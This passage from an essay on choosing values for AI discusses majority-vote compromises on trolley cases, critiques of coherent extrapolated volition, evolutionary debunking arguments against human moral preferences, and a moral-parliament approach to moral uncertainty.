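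A vote might produce a compromise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 20 people in 100 would forbid any sacrifice, 45 would allow the switch but not the push, and 35 would allow both. If the people at each extreme prefer the middle rule to the opposite extreme, the middle rule beats a complete ban by 80 votes to 20 and beats the most permissive rule by 65 to 35. But the 20 still have to live under a rule that they think permits wrongful killing, and winning a vote doesn't show that the majority is right.

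### Could everyone agree and be wrong?

Some critics don't want humanity's shared values to guide an AI at all. The essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* argues that extrapolation could lead to values its author rejects. For the author, a future guided by human values might even be worse than one in which an AI turned the world into paperclips, because it might contain far more suffering. Yudkowsky replies to such objections with the example of Dennis, who thinks fairness means he should own the world. If programmers made an exception for Dennis, they would have no principled reason to refuse anyone else. This is a good reason not to give one critic's values special treatment, but it doesn't show that the critic is wrong about what the future would contain.

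Dale and Saad question more generally whether human preferences are a good target. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is poor enough that an AI that followed our preferences could cause a catastrophe. Even preferences that everyone shares may have a suspect origin. They compare this to learning that someone once gave you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true, but you would no longer be justified in holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are suspect in the same way, because natural selection favored them for helping our ancestors reproduce, not for being correct.

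If such an argument works, agreement after reflection is poor evidence of moral truth. Evolution could have given everyone the same mistaken aversion, and people who share that bias might agree more, and more confidently, as they reflect. Some debunking arguments apply only to particular values. Greene argues that moral rules of the kind Nora follows are less justified than judgments based on consequences. Other debunking arguments apply to all moral values, including Ruth's concern for the five.

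A defender of extrapolation can reply that people who knew more would also know about evolution. If Nora learned that her aversion was only a relic of ancestral life, and decided on reflection that she shouldn't trust it, her extrapolated values would no longer include it. This reply works against arguments that discredit particular values, because she can use the rest of her values to judge them, but it fails against an argument that discredits all of them, since she would have nothing reliable left to judge with.

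But an argument that strong also undermines the alternatives. As Dale and Saad point out, a designer might tell an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, to avoid relying on our mistaken values. That decision would itself be a value judgment, which the argument would also discredit. So the argument gives no reason to prefer this target to human preferences. Human preferences are easier to measure, although Dale and Saad warn that this doesn't make them the right target.

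Some philosophers avoid the problem by denying that moral truth is independent of our attitudes. Sharon Street, whose work Dale and Saad discuss, holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's moral attitudes. On this view, evolution can't have led us away from an independent moral truth, because there isn't one. But if Ruth and Nora start with different attitudes, the procedure might construct different moral facts for them, and their disagreement about the switch would then have no single correct answer for an AI to find.

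Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent different moral views and bargain or vote over what to do. Views that seem more likely to be right usually get more seats. If a debunking argument made Nora's view seem less credible, her view would lose some seats but could keep others. Her delegates might then give way on the switch in return for a ban on the push.
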